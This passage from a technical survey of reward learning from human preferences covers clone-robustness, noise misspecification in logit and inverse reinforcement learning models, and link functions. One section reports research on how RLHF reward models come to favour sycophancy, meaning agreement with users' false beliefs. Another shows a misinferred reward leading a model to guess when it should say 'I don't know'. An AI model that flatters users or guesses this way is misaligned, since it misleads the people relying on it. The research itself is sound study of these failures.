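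Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and demonstrate it with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played judges with three different sets of tastes. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it after the researchers added near-copies of some answers. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in practice, because language models tend to give a few basic answers in many wordings when they answer the same prompt repeatedly. Procaccia and colleagues note that their single demonstration does not show how often the problem occurs.

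They weight each answer by how unusual it is. A program represents each answer as a point in space and gives it a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Two near-copies roughly split the weight that one would have had alone. If the two art descriptions each get half the weight of the others, the win rates in the example return to 55 percent for romance and 52.5 percent for food. In the Paris test, weighting kept the average rewards roughly the same with and without the near-copies.

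The method depends on how the program measures distance, just as LESS depends on the choice of features and the nested logit on the choice of nests. The proof that it works assumes that judges value nearby answers almost equally. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose of a drug may violate this assumption, because the program may place them close together even though one may cure the patient and the other may be fatal.

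Another approach drops the single reward and works directly with the pairwise votes. A maximal lottery is a random mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mixture. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares it with RLHF on simulated votes. With two options in the data, RLHF trained a model that almost always chose the majority's favourite. Adding a third option made the model switch almost entirely to the other original option, while the maximal lottery stayed with the majority's favourite. Exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are.

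## How far a wrong noise model distorts the inferred reward

No noise model describes people exactly, so an analyst who fits the logit rule needs to know how much a different kind of noise would distort the estimate. The distortion depends on how people's actual noise differs from logit noise and on whether the analyst wants to learn the best option, the relative weights of the options' features, or a full scale of value.

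### Weights that survive the wrong noise

Suppose a judge compares answers that differ in accuracy and brevity, and values a unit of accuracy at 3 and a unit of brevity at 1, but the noise in the judge's choices is not logistic. In 1983 the econometrician Paul Ruud found two conditions under which fitting the logit rule anyway still recovers the ratio of 3 to 1, given enough data. First, the choice probability must depend only on the difference in total value, z, as it does with Fechner error. Second, among pairs with the same z, the average difference in each feature must be proportional to z. The second condition holds if the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero.

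The argument has three steps.

1. At the best logit fit, the average of (feature difference) × (actual probability − predicted probability) over all pairs is zero for each feature. Otherwise, changing that feature's weight would improve the fit.
2. Try weights equal to the true ones multiplied by a constant c. Both probabilities then depend only on z, so the analyst can replace each feature difference with its average among pairs with the same z.
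3. That average is proportional to z. Every feature therefore imposes the same condition, and a single value of c satisfies it.

The wrong noise model changes only the overall scale, which was arbitrary anyway, but if the pairs don't meet the second condition, the ratio of the weights can be wrong however many judgements the analyst collects. Suppose the noise is logistic with β = 1 plus a 10 percent tremble, and the judge sees only pairs that differ by one unit in one feature. The judge picks the more accurate answer 90.7 percent of the time and the briefer one 70.8 percent of the time. The logit fit gives weights of 2.28 for accuracy and 0.89 for brevity, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

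Noise whose size depends on the features can distort the inferred reward more. In ordinary linear regression, such noise leaves the estimated weights correct on average, but Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed in 1985 that it biases them in the probit model, even with unlimited data. The same problem occurs with the logit rule. Suppose a judge compares an answer with "I don't know" and values the answer more by 1, whether its wording is plain or technical. Technical wording makes the comparison harder, so β is 2 for plain answers and 0.5 for technical ones. The judge then picks the plain answer over "I don't know" 88 percent of the time and the technical one 62 percent of the time. An analyst who sets β to 1 for both will conclude that technical wording lowers an answer's value by 1.5, although the judge doesn't mind it. If both answers were worse than "I don't know" by 1, the analyst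 would conclude that technical wording raises the value by 1.5.

The maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski proposed in 1975, avoids these problems by picking the weights that correctly predict the most choices. It requires only that the better option in each pair is more likely to be chosen, so the noise can have any shape and can vary with the features. In the example, the judge picks each answer over "I don't know" more than half the time, so the estimator ranks both answers above it. Carbone and Hey's model with a constant chance of a mistake leads to the same criterion, but Manski's argument justifies it for many other kinds of noise.

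The estimator cannot recover the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight does not change which option it predicts is better. It therefore cannot show how often a person will choose the better one. If the features vary continuously, it can still recover the ratios of the weights from the points where the more likely choice switches. Halving its error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit fit. It also fails when people usually pick the worse option, as most did with Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries.

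### Errors that the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the question to sequences of actions. They suppose the analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The model is robust to an error if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

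| Model the analyst assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximising | None | None, and it fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality, with a perfect planner's action values | Any noise that makes the best actions the likeliest and no action impossible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

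The condition for the Boltzmann model under the weaker standard is close to Manski's. To see what the stronger standard adds, suppose a person chooses once among three replies. They pick the best one with 70 percent probability and otherwise tremble, choosing among all three with equal probability.

| Reply | True value | How often the person picks it | Value inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
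| Right answer | 3 | 80% | 2.08 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The analyst correctly identifies the best reply but misranks some policies. A policy that always attempts an answer and is right 20 percent of the time has a true average value of 0.6, less than the 1 for saying "I don't know". Under the inferred values, that policy averages 0.42 and saying "I don't know" gets 0, so a language model that maximised the inferred reward would guess whenever it had any chance of being right. For a single decision, two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ at most in their zero point and unit, as with expected utilities. The Boltzmann model guarantees that the inferred and true rewards meet this condition only if the person's noise is logistic.

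An analyst who assumes perfect maximising cannot allow for errors, so they must treat every action the person takes as one of the best. In the example, they would infer the same reward for all three replies.

The Boltzmann model fails even the weaker standard when people follow the maximum causal entropy model, because they may often take an action that a perfect planner would avoid. None of the three models meets that standard when the analyst is wrong about the discount factor γ or the effects of actions.

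### Small errors with large consequences

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions. They remove from each reward the shaping terms and anything else that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to the same length, and measure how far apart the two results are. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means the rankings are exactly opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. In the example with three replies, the distance is 0.17.

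If behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, then nearly identical behaviour can provably come from rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. Suppose a person with β = 1 values coffee at 10.01 and tea at 10. They pick coffee 50.25 percent of the time. If the values are swapped, they pick it 49.75 percent of the time, so opposite rewards change the choice rate by only half a percentage point. An analyst cannot exclude this case by considering only large rewards, because the 10 that both drinks share makes the reward large without affecting any choice.

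The harm from the mistake depends on why the choices are so even. If the person hardly cares which drink they get, a helper who always brings the wrong one reduces their reward by 0.01 each time. But the frequencies would be the same if the drinks differed by 10 and the person chose carelessly, with β = 0.001, and the helper would then reduce their reward by 10 each time.

However close the assumed discount factor γ is to the true one, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the truth. Suppose a driver can go straight home, for a reward of 0, or stop for a burger, which brings pleasure now and indigestion at the next step. The driver's γ is 0.90, and their choices show that stopping is worth 1 less than going home. An analyst who assumes γ is 0.92 can explain this with a reward of 91 for the pleasure and −100 for the indigestion, since 91 − 0.92 × 100 = −1. With the true γ, the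 same rewards make stopping worth 1 more than going home. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the pleasure and indigestion are larger.

An analyst who keeps using 0.92 in the same situation will still conclude that the driver should go home, because the errors in the reward and in γ cancel. Ruling out huge rewards that nearly offset each other also limits the effect of a wrong γ. If no reward is larger than 10, an error of 0.02 in γ changes the value of stopping by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, provided the true reward satisfies them.

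Analysts can seldom be sure of γ, because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, more steeply over the near future than the distant one, so no single γ describes them.

Mistakes about the effects of actions can be just as serious. In an example based on one of theirs, a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. The person's reward is −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. The average is 1, so the person keeps stepping right. An analyst who thinks the floor is dry will infer that the person likes moving straight to the right, but on a dry floor the person would avoid that move.

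These results are compatible with the Boltzmann model's tolerance of many kinds of noise. The proof of that tolerance assumes that the analyst knows γ and the effects of actions, and needs only the best policy for the environment where the person acted. Both papers also study the worst case, where even one reward function that misleads the analyst counts as a failure. They therefore rule out certain guarantees but don't show that large errors are typical.

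### When the error stays bounded

In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that if the log likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that it falls steeply on every side of the best-fitting reward, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. But they too constructed small, carefully chosen biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They tested their conclusions in control tasks with simulated and human data.

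Under the logit rule for two options, a small error in choice shares distorts the inferred values more when choices are nearly unanimous. If a misjudged bias raises the share of people choosing A from 73 to 74 percent, the inferred difference in value rises by 0.05. If it raises the share from 98.9 to 99.9 percent, the inferred difference rises by 2.4. When nearly everyone chooses the same option, the likelihood is almost flat, so a wide range of values fits about equally well. Estimates are therefore more stable when the options are close in value.

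Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and leave open whether strong concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. By that measure, the rewards of the two people choosing between coffee and tea are only 0.014 apart, even though their preferences are opposite. The measure is reasonable if a small difference in reward means a small loss to the person, but misleading if the person's choices were careless.

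### Simulated people with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen, so that they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. They created each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism, overconfidence about controlling chance events and strong aversion to losses. In each of 20 small random environments, a simulated person had one of 64 possible rewards, and a program calculated the probability of each reward after observing up to 30 of the person's actions.

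Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 reduced the program's accuracy far more than the biases did when the program modelled them correctly. The assumption could even make the program less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

For example, suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. A short-sighted person never looks far enough ahead to notice the distant reward, so they always take the nearby one, even though the distant one is actually worth 4.

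| Model the observer assumes | Belief that the distant reward is worth 4, after one trip | Same belief after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted person | 50% | 50% |
| Logit rule, β = 2 | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| Logit rule, β = 0.2 | 41% | 3% |

The first observer learns nothing, which is correct. The second becomes confident of a falsehood after a single trip.

A known bias can also make behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the car merged between two others whatever the reward was. With only three or five steps of planning, the car left the road to overtake if the driver cared enough about speed, so its behaviour gave some information about the reward. Logit noise can help in the same way, because a perfect maximiser's choice shows which option is best but not by how much.

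The program often inferred the reward better with a model that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength than with Boltzmann rationality. It also did better with a model that had the wrong kind of short-sightedness (a limited planning horizon instead of a low γ, or vice versa).

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler remedy, which was to keep the logit rule but estimate β. They found the β that best explained a simulated person's behaviour under four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and used it to infer an unknown reward. Compared with a default β of 1, this reduced the loss when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help when the person was optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Even where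 it helped, it often performed much worse than a program with the correct model of the bias.

The two studies are compatible because Chan and colleagues held β fixed at a high value, and part of the harm they found was overconfidence, which a lower β reduces. In the table, lowering β from 2 to 0.2 makes the observer learn much less from the first trip. But its belief still shifts in the wrong direction, and after ten trips it is nearly certain of the falsehood. Estimating β can therefore limit the damage from a small amount of biased behaviour, but it doesn't remove the bias.

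Fitting β also works best when one value describes the person across different rewards. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β was fairly constant for short-sighted people but varied from reward to reward for optimistic ones. Even a good fit was not enough to identify the reward. When γ was 0.1, the logit rule matched the simulated behaviour closely, but many rewards explained that behaviour about equally well.

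They recommend erring on the side of a low β. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits at least as well as any other at every β, and a low value only makes the observer more cautious. This advice is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, changing only the inferred reward's scale, when there is unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person and no limit on the size of the reward. With few observations, β determines how much the observer concludes from each one.

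A small study with seven real users gave similar results. They gave demonstrations by steering through a grid with slippery controls, which was hard, and compared pairs of paths, which was easy. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The method requires people to pursue a reward that the experimenter has chosen, which is practical for a game but harder for a judgement about tone or politics. A β estimated in one setting also may not apply in another.

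### A reversed preference gap

Reward models for language can also get the direction of a preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. It examines when judges' preferences lead a reward model to favour agreement over correction, using the average log odds that judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in average fitted reward between the two kinds of answer. For judges who do not follow it, the paper gives a counterexample in which the average log odds favour agreement but the best Bradley-Terry fit does not.

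Disagreement between judges is enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose there are three agreeing answers and one correction. Eighty percent of judges rank the first agreeing answer top and the correction second, and split evenly over the order of the other two. Another 10 percent prefer the second agreeing answer, then the first, then the correction, then the third. The last 10 percent prefer the third agreeing answer, then the first, then the correction, then the second. The exception is one judge in a thousand, from the largest group, who puts the correction above the first agreeing answer. The developer samples every pair equally often.

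| Agreeing answer | Share who prefer it to the correction | Log odds | Fitted reward, with the correction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Second | 10% | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Third | 10% | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Average | 40% | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The average log odds favour agreement because of one very lopsided comparison. The fitted rewards favour correction, which wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Neither is obviously the right summary of what these judges want, but a developer who used the average log odds to predict the reward model's behaviour would wrongly expect it to favour agreement.

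Shapira and colleagues also proved that the reward model must favour agreement if the average log odds in favour of the agreeing answer exceed ε/[δ(1 − δ)]. Here ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers, and every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.22. If probabilities can be as extreme as 99.9 percent, the threshold is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

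Shapira and colleagues wrote questions that contained a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. These tests do not separate the effect of a poor Bradley-Terry fit from the effect of judges who like agreement.

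### Tests of other link functions

The link function turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's cumulative normal curve would probably change little, because the two are nearly identical. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a larger change. Its model gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 instead of a single reward. The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. If the ratings were continuous and had Gumbel noise of a fixed size, this would be the Bradley-Terry model. But the distribution can have two peaks, for example when some judges love an answer and others hate it.

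The paper reports improvements of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models, but many of those models used different language models and training data. In a more direct comparison using the same 32-billion-parameter language model, replacing the new objective with Bradley-Terry lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 percent across the benchmarks. A test on role-playing conversations with a smaller model also included Bradley-Terry with a margin, which requires a larger gap between the two rewards. The table gives the average of four accuracy measures.

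| Method | Trained on role-play data | Trained on role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Distribution of ratings | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Distribution of ratings, with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

Without quality labels, the new method performed about as well as Bradley-Terry with a margin. On simple pairs in the mixed-data test, it picked the better answer 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for Bradley-Terry with a margin. The clearest gain came from labeling answers as good, normal or bad, which gives the model information that comparisons lack.

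The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the link function, because the new method represents rewards differently and reads the ratings from the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, without adding an output layer. Imai and colleagues' larger gain from averaging over β came from a different kind of training, so the two results are hard to compare.

Most of these benchmarks check whether the better answer receives the higher score. A wrong link function can preserve that order while distorting the gaps between scores, as it did for the three replies above. To test the gaps, developers could train a language model on the rewards and check whether the minimum chance of being right at which it guesses matches the minimum that judges would accept.
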